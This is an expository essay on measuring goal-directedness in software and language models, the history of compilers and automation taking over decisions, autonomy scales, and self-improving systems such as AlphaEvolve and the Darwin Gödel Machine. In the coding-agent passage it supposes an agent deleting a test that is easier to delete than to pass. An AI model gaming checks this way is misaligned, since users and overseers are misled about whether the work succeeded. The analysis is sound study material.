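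Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use examples like these to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse next to a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it moves. Because moving at random would get the mouse there as well as any other behaviour, the formula gives it a score of 0 even if it badly wants to reach the black hole. This is less damaging than it sounds, because MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness in a system's behaviour, and no behaviour could provide such evidence here.

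The objection about how precisely to state a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese and no other food, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can separate them by adding a second piece or some grain, but there will always be finer distinctions that the new maze doesn't test. The experimenter can reasonably stop at the distinctions that matter for some purpose, but then the purpose helps determine the answer.

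Rajcic and Søgaard also show how difficult the calculation becomes with two mice. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's rule, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A trading program usually faces the same problem, because many of the orders it responds to come from other trading programs.

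### Measuring language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked a different question: whether a model uses all the ability it has to reach a goal that someone gives it. A weak chess player who tries hard may lose every game and still be fully goal-directed in this sense. Their formula is:

```
goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)
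```

In one task, each model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone, then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured as well during the full task. If towers from random pairs average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 18 and the model's actual towers average 17, the model scores 2/3 because it gained 2 of the 3 centimetres that its measuring ability could have added.

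The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. No model appeared fully goal-directed on the tower task or on a harder one that combined measuring, planning and building, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without taking more.

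The scores differed from performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which is some evidence that the score reflects the model and not just the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement did not bring it close to its full ability.

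A low score doesn't always mean a weak goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which could lead them to stop measuring early. A high score doesn't show that something is an agent either, since a thermostat that makes full use of its one ability would score 1.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of square grids and had it walk to a goal one step at a time. The model made an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, as the model made no mistakes on open grids but chose an optimal move only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting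 the maps made no significant difference.

The model could also pursue a subgoal. When a locked door blocked the way, it collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could predict most of what the model did by assuming that it was trying to reach the goal, but would predict it better by also assuming a mild attraction to keys.

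A wrong move can come from a weak goal or from a mistaken belief about the map. To separate the two, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the map represented in the model's internal values. The reconstructions were right for roughly 70% of squares. They showed the approximate positions of the model and the goal, but were inaccurate for walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map.

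This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map, but the figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will match by chance. The researchers also found that altering the internal values in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, did not change the model's moves. They therefore haven't shown that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

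### The three tests on the six programs

Apart from the thermostat's first two entries, this table gives estimates based on how each program works, not results from running the tests.

| Program | Simpler to describe as an agent than as a device | Changes its own rule when its actions have new effects | Better predicted by a goal than by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About equal | No | Yes: a steady temperature |
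| Route planner | Yes | Only for changes in its data | Yes: short journeys, if drivers follow it |
| Backup daemon | No | No | Yes: up-to-date copies |
| Compiler | Where it searches | Only if engineers update its data | Yes: fast programs |
| Trading program | Depends on the strategy | If it re-estimates its own model | Probably, but hard to measure |
| Coding agent | Yes | Often, during a task | Yes: passing tests |

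The thermostat and the backup daemon do well only in the last column, because MEG compares a goal with random guessing, which is easy to beat. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with the best mechanical rules. The goal of keeping a recent copy of every file predicts most of what the daemon copies, but only its short list of rules predicts all of it, as well as the 2 a.m. start and the deletion of copies after 30 days.

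The daemon's timetable can also mislead an observer. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measured how much a simulated system's choices could affect its surroundings. A fixed schedule scored one bit of control when wrongly modelled as the system's own choice, and zero otherwise. An observer who thinks the daemon decides to run at two makes the same mistake, since the administrator chose the hour.

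The route planner recommends another road when its data show a jam, so it adapts to some changes in what its advice will achieve. But it wouldn't adapt to a driver who always did the opposite of what it suggested. It would keep recommending the best route and the driver would keep avoiding it, whereas the mouse on very slippery ice learned to set off the wrong way. If nobody follows the planner's advice, its MEG for short journeys falls to zero, although its code hasn't changed. Similarly, the compiler's search adapts to a new processor only after an engineer updates the list of how long each instruction takes.

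A trading firm would have trouble computing MEG for its program because the calculation requires trying other policies in the same environment, and replayed prices don't react to new orders.

The coding agent does well in every column, though its result in the middle one depends on how an observer describes the agent. If a command stops working, the agent can read the error message and use a different command. Its language model usually stays the same, so an observer could say either that the agent has changed its policy or that one fixed policy has responded to a new input. The first description makes it an agent by the causal test, while the second groups it with the trained policies that Kenton and colleagues generally exclude.

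The coding agent's goal is also hard to identify. "Make the tests pass" and "make the program work" predict the same edits in most tasks, so they get nearly the same MEG. They predict different edits when a test is easier to delete than to pass, so a user who wants to know which goal predicts the agent better has to include such cases.

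## How compilers and automation took over decisions

In 1951, programmers decided where in a computer's memory each number and instruction would go. Few do so now, because compilers make that decision and many others. People have therefore delegated a great deal to software that hardly anyone regards as an agent.

### From copying code to choosing registers

Grace Hopper's group at the Eckert-Mauchly Computer Corporation programmed UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. They often reused subroutines, pieces of code for common jobs such as calculating a sine, and copied them by hand from one program to another. Line numbers in each subroutine started at zero, so anyone who put one in the middle of a program had to add the right amount to every address in it. Hopper (1978), in *Keynote Address*, recalled that programmers were "lousy adders" and no better at copying, and might copy a B as a 13.

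Between October 1951 and May 1952, Hopper wrote A-0, a program that did the copying and adding. A programmer gave it a list of code words, each standing for a subroutine, and specified the inputs and results. A-0 fetched the subroutines from a library, corrected their addresses and joined them end to end. It did little to make the resulting program faster. In *The Education of a Computer*, Hopper (1952) nevertheless wrote that "the compiling routine is the programmer", and expected a well-stocked library to cut programming time from weeks to hours. Critics told her that a computer couldn't write programs because it had no imagination. She replied that people had already put their skill into the compiler, and that she could make a computer do anything she could "completely define".

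People called this kind of work automatic programming, and by 1954 it had a poor reputation. The early systems made computers run five or ten times slower, according to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981). John Backus led a group at IBM that wanted to translate formulas automatically into machine code that ran nearly as fast as an expert's. They had a strong economic reason, because programming and debugging could account for three quarters of the cost of running a computer.

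Their compiler, FORTRAN, took over harder decisions than A-0 had. One was how to use the index registers, small stores inside the processor that helped it step through lists of numbers. The IBM 704 had only three. Lois Haibt wrote a section of the compiler that simulated a program's execution to estimate how often each part would run. Sheldon Best wrote another that assigned the registers. In code without branches, if all three were full, it freed the one whose next use was furthest away.

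IBM distributed FORTRAN in April 1957. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much as a handwritten one, and that programming often took a tenth of the time. The programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones. The cost figure came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract. It was based on different jobs, so part of the saving may reflect which ones the company chose to do in FORTRAN. But customers seem to have been convinced, because within about 18 months FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the 66 machines equipped to use it.

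The compiler's output surprised even the people who had written the compiler. In *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus (1978) said they would sometimes suspect an error, study the code carefully and find that it was correct. Whoever had written the relevant section of the compiler could still explain what had happened. People had planned every kind of change the compiler made, though not the finished code that resulted.

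### One optimisation, line by line

Suppose a table has 50 rows and 100 columns, and a program adds up the numbers in row 3. FORTRAN stored tables one column after another, so neighbouring numbers in a row were 50 places apart in memory. Leaving out some details of the 704, a literal translation would be:

```
for column = 1 to 100:
    address = start + (3 − 1) + (column − 1) × 50
    total = total + memory[address]
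```

The first part of the address, `start + (3 − 1)`, is the same every time, so the compiler can move it out of the loop. The rest goes up by 50 each time, from 0 to 50 to 100 and so on, so the program can add 50 to the previous address instead of multiplying:

```
address = start + 2
for column = 1 to 100:
    total = total + memory[address]
    address = address + 50
```

The new version reads the same 100 numbers in the same order, but it no longer needs 100 multiplications to find them. It would give the wrong total if something else in the loop changed the column number, for example by skipping from column 20 to column 60. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller, who wrote this part of FORTRAN, found it impractical to trace every way a program might change such a number. Their part of the compiler used the faster method only when a DO statement, FORTRAN's command for repeating steps, controlled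 the column number. This restriction ruled out some safe improvements, but it meant the method never relied on a guess about how the column number would change.

### Handing over more decisions

Later compilers also chose the order of instructions. A processor may wait a long time for a number from memory, and a compiler can fill that time by moving up instructions that don't need the number.

In the 1970s, database software began to choose how to answer a question. Suppose a shop's manager asks for last week's orders from customers in Iceland. The shop had 50,000 orders last week, and its 300 Icelandic customers have each placed about 20 orders in total. The database can look up the customer for each of the 50,000 orders, or check the dates of the 6,000 orders from Icelandic customers. A program called a query planner uses counts stored in the database to estimate how long each method would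 take, and here it would choose the second. If the counts are out of date, it may choose the slower method, but the manager will still get the right list.

Some software also takes measurements while it is running. Compilers for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, count how often each part of a program runs and translate the busiest parts into faster code. If a variable has always held a whole number so far, they may produce code that relies on this, with a check that returns the program to slower code if it stops being true. FFTW, a library for analysing signals, can time several ways of doing the same calculation on a user's computer and keep the fastest.

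Unlike an ordinary compiler, FFTW can adapt to a new processor without an engineer's help by rerunning its timings. Few people would call FFTW an agent, but this adaptation is some evidence of agency under the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, because the library changes its method when the same choice would affect speed differently.

### What counted as automatic

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Some people hoped that automatic programming would help. Parnas had heard that promise throughout his career, and the oldest paper he knew on the subject dated from the 1940s. Its author, Saul Gorn, wanted programmers to write a short code such as CLA and have the computer punch the right holes in a paper tape. Later, "automatic programming"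 referred to FORTRAN and similar languages. Parnas concluded that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers already had.

Other accounts support Parnas. A University of Texas web page, also titled *Automatic Programming*, explains that "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice". The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automatic programming* reports that by the 1970s the phrase was coming to cover software that would work out an algorithm from a description of the problem. Parnas expected programs produced that way to be hopelessly slow. Database queries are a partial exception. The manager describes a list without saying how to find it, and the planner usually finds it quickly, though it can only do this for questions about tables.

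The system administrator in the 2012 debate described the same shift by calling C, once considered a high-level language, a "portable assembler". (An assembler translates short codes into machine instructions, nearly one for one, much as Gorn's system would have done.) C had changed much less than programmers' idea of what counted as high-level.

The word "agent" may shift in a similar way. In 1952, people thought that writing a program took imagination, but few would now credit A-0 with any. When Hopper's managers later told her that computers couldn't understand English words, she answered that she never expected a computer to understand anything, and that her new compiler would only compare patterns of bits. Parnas saw the same shift in artificial intelligence, where a program might seem intelligent until people saw how it worked. A coding agent may likewise seem less like an agent once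 everybody has one.

This only affects how readily people use the word. "Automatic" describes a system relative to current practice, so its meaning changes as practice does. Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent doesn't depend on current practice, so a thermostat meets it now just as it did in 1952, however ordinary thermostats have become.

### Why nobody has to approve the compiler's choices

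A compiler can make thousands of choices without consulting anyone because all the permitted options give the same answer. The part of the FORTRAN compiler that handled arithmetic sometimes rearranged formulas beyond recognition, but always, Backus wrote, "without changing their meaning". For any valid input, the new program must produce a result that the original allowed, though its running time and memory use may change. A programmer asked to approve each change would usually only have to decide which version was faster, and the compiler is better at that.

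Only some of this software is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. An ordinary compiler leaves a person to run the finished program, but the choices of query planners and run-time compilers take effect at once. People still treat query planners and run-time compilers as tools because their choices are supposed to affect only speed and memory. When a choice changes an answer, engineers treat it as a bug, which they can often confirm by turning the optimisations off and running the program again.

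However, the compiler preserves the meaning that the language's rules give a program, which may differ from what its author intended. Suppose a C programmer wants to catch a number that has grown too large to store:

```
if (x + 1 < x) report_overflow();
```

On most processors, adding one to the largest whole number that fits gives a large negative number, so comparing `x + 1` with `x` looks like a sensible way to check for overflow. But C doesn't define what happens when ordinary whole numbers overflow, and a compiler may assume that they never do. It can then treat `x + 1` as always greater than `x` and may delete the check. This will surprise someone who thinks of C as a portable assembler, because an assembler would have kept the check.

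### Optimisations that give something up

Compilers have options that turn on some of the lossy optimisations that made the administrator uneasy. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers with only about 16 significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because adding 1 to a number that large doesn't change the stored digits.

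A compiler normally has to keep floating-point arithmetic in the order the programmer wrote. The `-ffast-math` option in the compilers GCC and Clang lets them change that order, which can make a program much faster because the processor can then do several additions at once. The option can also make results less accurate. William Kahan devised a way of adding long lists of numbers accurately by calculating the rounding error at each step and correcting for it at the next. With the option on, the compiler can apply the rules of ordinary algebra, in which that error is always zero, so it may remove the correction.

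The programmer, not the compiler, decides whether the loss is acceptable when turning on the option, often for a whole program at a time. The option may be safe for a video game, where a slightly misplaced shadow does no harm, but risky for calculations used to design a bridge.

An MP3 encoder makes finer judgements. At 128 kilobits per second, a common setting, it must fit the sound into about an eleventh of the data a CD uses. It splits the sound into bands by pitch and estimates what a listener would notice in each. For example, a loud note can hide a quieter one close to it in pitch, so the encoder can store the quieter note less precisely or drop it. Engineers based these estimates on listening tests. The estimates work less well for sudden sounds such as castanets, where poor encoding can add a faint smear of noise before each click.

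The encoder therefore contains a rough model of human hearing, and uses it to decide which parts of the sound people won't miss. It applies the same model whether or not anyone listens, so it still doesn't have a goal of pleasing them. A streaming service could go further with a program that lowered the sound quality for some customers and tracked whether they stopped listening. The program would then be in a feedback loop with its customers, and if it kept whichever settings saved the most data without losing subscribers, it might learn which people would put up with bad sound.

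The administrator's unease suggests dividing programs by what they might discard, rather than by whether they can think up new optimisations. A program that applies one old, simple rule may need supervision if the rule discards something people value, while even an inventive compiler can work unsupervised as long as it preserves a program's meaning.

### Measuring how much people have handed over

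Engineers in other fields have tried to put the handing over of decisions on a scale. One of the best-known scales comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater machines that people operate from a distance. Its ten levels are roughly:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
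| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then tells the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Carries it out and decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

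A route planner is at level 3 or 4. An optimising compiler is at about level 8, because it makes changes without asking but will list many of them on request. A coding agent that waits for approval before each command is only at level 5. The scale measures how little a person is involved in a decision, whatever the decision is about. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, where they rated four jobs separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

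The engineering organisation SAE International classifies self-driving cars on a scale from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching in some conditions but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car doesn't need a driver to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adapts these levels to AI agents, so that an agent at level 3 decides when to hand control back to a human.

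Other proposals for AI agents measure different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its example is an agent asked to help a user understand generative AI's effect on the US economy. The agent has the same abilities at all five levels, so autonomy in this sense is the developer's choice. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a scale from systems that can do a single automated task to systems that can do every task "without oversight or control". This combines how much a system can do with how closely people watch it. A compiler works with hardly any oversight, which puts it near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it would be near the bottom of this one because it does only one task.

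*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks systems by how much an AI model's output controls what a program does next. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. The paper argues that people give up more control at each level. That may be true of language models, but writing and running new code can't fully explain the loss of control, because a web browser's JavaScript compiler routinely does both.

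*Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests, even though an agent can do well on them and still have to ask permission for everything. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore rates each agent separately on what it can do and what an organisation allows it to do. Capability only partly determines permission. This approach seems the most useful of these proposals for someone deciding whether an agent may delete files. None of the scales measures whether a system has goals of its own.

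### The hardest tasks are left to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can make the work left to people harder. These scales can obscure this by giving the impression that each level leaves people with less to do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, studied the people who ran industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators an "arbitrary collection of tasks", usually including watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

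Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has only watched screens for years may have lost this skill, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Some who controlled plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm may not have time. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants relied on skills people had learned while running them manually, which later operators would never acquire.

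Watching is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Asking them to write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company has installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to check those decisions.

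Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that supports part of her argument. People doing a simulated control task benefited most when the computer carried out their actions for them, but this also made them recover less well if the automation failed. More recently, the blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applied Bainbridge's argument to office workers who supervise AI agents.

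Compilers had the same effect in a milder form. Most programmers no longer read machine code, so when a compiler has a bug, they depend on the few people who still can. In 1957, FORTRAN's customers sent in a stream of telegrams about errors, and the programmers who had written its six sections spent months tracking them down. They had time to do this because a faulty calculation can usually wait while someone finds the error, whereas a fault in a chemical plant often can't.

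### How far the comparison with agents goes

Compilers and query planners have taken over an enormous number of decisions without acquiring any goal that people didn't give them. This is good evidence that counting a program's decisions is a poor way to tell whether it is an independent agent. It is much weaker evidence that people can safely hand decisions to AI agents, because a compiler has an exact standard for which changes are allowed. Its engineers can also explain each kind of change it makes, as FORTRAN's developers could, but nobody wrote the rules by which a language model chooses its next command.

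Most work that people give to agents has no such standard. A user who asks a coding agent to make a shop's website faster probably hasn't specified everything that must stay the same. The agent might compress the photographs, remove a slow feature that only blind customers use, or save copies of the prices and refresh them once a day. Each of these is a lossy optimisation. The agent has to judge what the shop can do without, and it has no equivalent of the listening tests used to develop MP3.

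## Whether improving the improver makes an agent

A compiler applies optimisations that its engineers devised. The system administrator in the 2012 debate thought an independent agent would have to devise new ones, and considered this "presently a bit difficult" for software. Software can now do this, sometimes for its own code, so we can check the administrator's claim about agents against working systems.

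Applied to a program's own code, the claim is that self-optimisation, in which a program improves its own code, settings or search method, is both necessary and sufficient for independent agency. If it is sufficient, any program that improves itself is an independent agent. The administrator asserted only that self-optimisation is necessary and doubted that it is sufficient. Both parts need testing, because a boundary for sorting programs must include every independent agent and exclude all other programs.

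### Four kinds of self-improvement

Suppose the nightly backup takes three hours and the administrator wants it to finish sooner. The daemon could time itself copying four, eight and sixteen files at once, and keep the fastest setting. The signal-analysis library FFTW already tunes itself in a similar way. The daemon could also run its own source code through an optimising compiler, which applies a fixed list of optimisations, and restart from the result.

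A more inventive daemon might write changes to its code that nobody had listed, test them and keep the ones that worked. It might find, for example, that comparing the sizes of two files first lets it skip many slow comparisons of their contents. It might also improve the way it looks for such changes, by recording which kinds have worked before and trying those first. This daemon would be improving the improver, and its later discoveries might come faster than its earlier ones.

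### A compiler that compiles itself

Engineers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can translate its own source code. Suppose they first build a new compiler with optimisations turned off, and this build takes 60 seconds to translate the compiler's source code. They then use it to translate the same source with optimisations turned on. The resulting compiler does the same job in 50 seconds, so it is 20% faster.

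If the fast compiler now translates the source again, it finishes sooner than the slow build did, but it produces an exact copy of itself because it applies the same rules to the same source. The developers of the GCC compiler use this as a test. They build the compiler three times in a row, and a difference between the last two builds usually means there is a bug.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky used this example to show that a program can improve itself without getting any better at improving itself. He noted an exception, in which the compiler knows of more possible optimisations than it has time to try and stops after an hour. A compiler that is 20% faster can try 20% more of them in that hour. If the benefit is proportional to the number it tries, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic, the next version is 24% faster than the original, the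 one after that is 24.8% faster, and the total speedup never passes 25%.

Here each gain is a fifth of the one before: 20, then 4, then 0.8. If the first gain is *g* and each round yields a fraction *k* of the last, then:

```
total = g + g×k + g×k² + g×k³ + ...
      = g / (1 − k)     if k is less than 1
```

The second line follows because multiplying the series by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so subtracting *k* times the total from the total leaves *g*. With *g* at 20% and *k* at 0.2, the total is 20/0.8, or 25%. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total grows without limit. The table shows the total gain when the first gain is 20%.

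| k | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24.8% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 130% | 199% | 200% |
| 1 | 60% | 200% | 1,000% | None |
| 1.1 | 66% | 319% | About 23,300% | None |

After three rounds, a *k* of 0.9 would be hard to tell from a *k* of 1.1, especially if the measurements were noisy. The formula also holds *k* constant, but in practice *k* may fall as a program uses up the easy improvements. And the formula counts rounds rather than time, though a round may take a minute or a year.

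### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

Yudkowsky took the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction produces. When *k* is 0.9994, the reaction dies out, although each starting neutron leads to about 1,700 in total. At 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing.

He argued that people have never been able to include their own brains in the loop. They have used knowledge to gain more knowledge, but natural selection built the brain, and its basic workings have hardly changed in the last ten thousand years. An AI could close the loop. If someone asks it to write a better version of the algorithm that stores its own memories, it can switch to the new version and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

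Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $100 in ten years if its owner spends the interest, but more if the owner buys bonds with it. Growth changes from linear (*y* = *mt*) to exponential (d*y*/d*t* = *my*). He didn't think such equations could describe a real AI, but he thought self-improvement would probably either stop almost at once or take off within weeks or hours, because steady growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

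Hanson, an economist, had already considered tools that help people make better tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people think, including about how to improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to outpacing everyone else. Hanson concluded that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. In a later post he compared minds to cities. Nobody redesigns New York with one insight, because its parts depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands.

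Yudkowsky replied that a mouse doesn't design better mice, so *k* was below 1. Hanson asked why only changes to a mind's own design should count as recursion, since every important invention adds to the things people can improve.

Both accepted that improvements can lead to further improvements, but they disagreed about where *k* might exceed 1. If *k* exceeds 1 only for a whole economy, where millions of people share their discoveries, a single program working alone will soon stop finding improvements. Neither argument settles whether such a program would be an agent, because a process can have a *k* above 1 without pursuing anything, as a nuclear chain reaction can.

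### Early programs that invented or improved

In 1987 the computer scientist Alexia Massalin described a superoptimiser, a program that tried every possible sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until it found one that did a given job. It found a four-instruction method for working out whether a number is positive, negative or zero without jumping to another part of the program. No engineer had listed that trick, so the superoptimiser had found a new optimisation 25 years before the administrator's comment. But it didn't improve its own search.

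Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, also from the 1980s, could improve its own search. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which suggested new ones. It could even apply those heuristics to themselves. For instance, it began with "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer further changes, even though Lenat weeded out bad heuristics. His help also makes it hard to know how much of the victory came from self-improvement.

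Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from this. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight into the structure of its problems, so it searched too blindly. Lenat himself concluded that it knew too little about the world, and he went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of everyday facts typed in by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. If Lenat is right, a cleverer design alone won't set off rapid self-improvement, because the program also needs a great deal of knowledge.

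Learned optimisers apply the idea to neural networks. Engineers usually train a network using a formula like the one that found the square root of two earlier, with a step size they pick themselves. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a second, small network. In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues started with a group of randomly initialised learned optimisers and used them to train themselves, without any hand-designed optimiser. Progress was slow at first and sped up as the optimisers got better at training.

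### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduces a Google DeepMind system of the same name that uses language models to search for better programs. The system keeps a database of candidate programs. In each round it puts some of the better ones into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models write altered versions. A program called an evaluator then runs and scores the new versions, and the results go into the database for later rounds.

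AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. Other discoveries saved Google money, including a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

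AlphaEvolve also made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it sped up the production of its own main component. The time saving alone gives a very weak loop. If a 1% saving let Google do 1% more of the same work, and this produced 1% as much further improvement, *k* would be 0.01 and the total gain would be about 1.01%. The loop would be stronger if Google used the saved time to make a better Gemini that wrote better programs, but the 1% figure doesn't measure this.

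A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the system to design the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also gave engineers ideas for new compiler optimisations that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. This is very close to what the administrator had in mind in 2012.

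AlphaEvolve doesn't choose what to improve. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that led the system to valid solutions. People now write the score instead of the algorithm, and they often discover what they wanted only by seeing which bad solutions score well.

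### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved the change was an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system begins with one coding agent, made of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that have scored well and have few offspring. The parent examines a record of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

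After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view only the relevant lines of a file, to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only its latest version did worse, because one bad change made the next harder to recover from.

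In the most relevant comparison, a version in which the original agent wrote every change improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. Improving the improver therefore seems to have mattered. The changes also raised the score of a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%, so they didn't just compensate for one model's weaknesses. On SWE-bench, though, the best agent only roughly equalled the best openly available human-designed agent, and the run took about two weeks.

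### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. It also relied on its task being programming, since an agent that gets better at programming gets better at reprogramming itself, while one that gets better at writing poetry does not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, which can edit both.

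They tested it on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and on writing a scoring rule to train a simulated four-legged robot. Each number is the median of five runs on test tasks the agents hadn't seen.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperagents with the improver fixed | 0 | 0.21 |
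| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The starting agent scored zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. When the researchers adapted the original Darwin Gödel Machine to these tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 and 0.35, not significantly worse than Hyperagents. Making the improver editable mainly saved people the work of adapting it.

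The researchers then gave the evolved improvers the new task of producing agents that grade answers to mathematical olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, these improvers raised the score from zero to 0.62, while the original improver made no progress. They had developed methods useful for almost any task, such as tracking scores over time and keeping notes. One note recorded that the latest version was accepting 94% of answers because an earlier change had overcorrected.

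This is good evidence that a program can learn to improve programs, but weak evidence that the improvement speeds up. In a longer test, the evolved system and the original system, which started from scratch, could both keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds. The evolved system reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain. If the early lead had kept compounding, the gap should have been wider, although gains also become harder at higher scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

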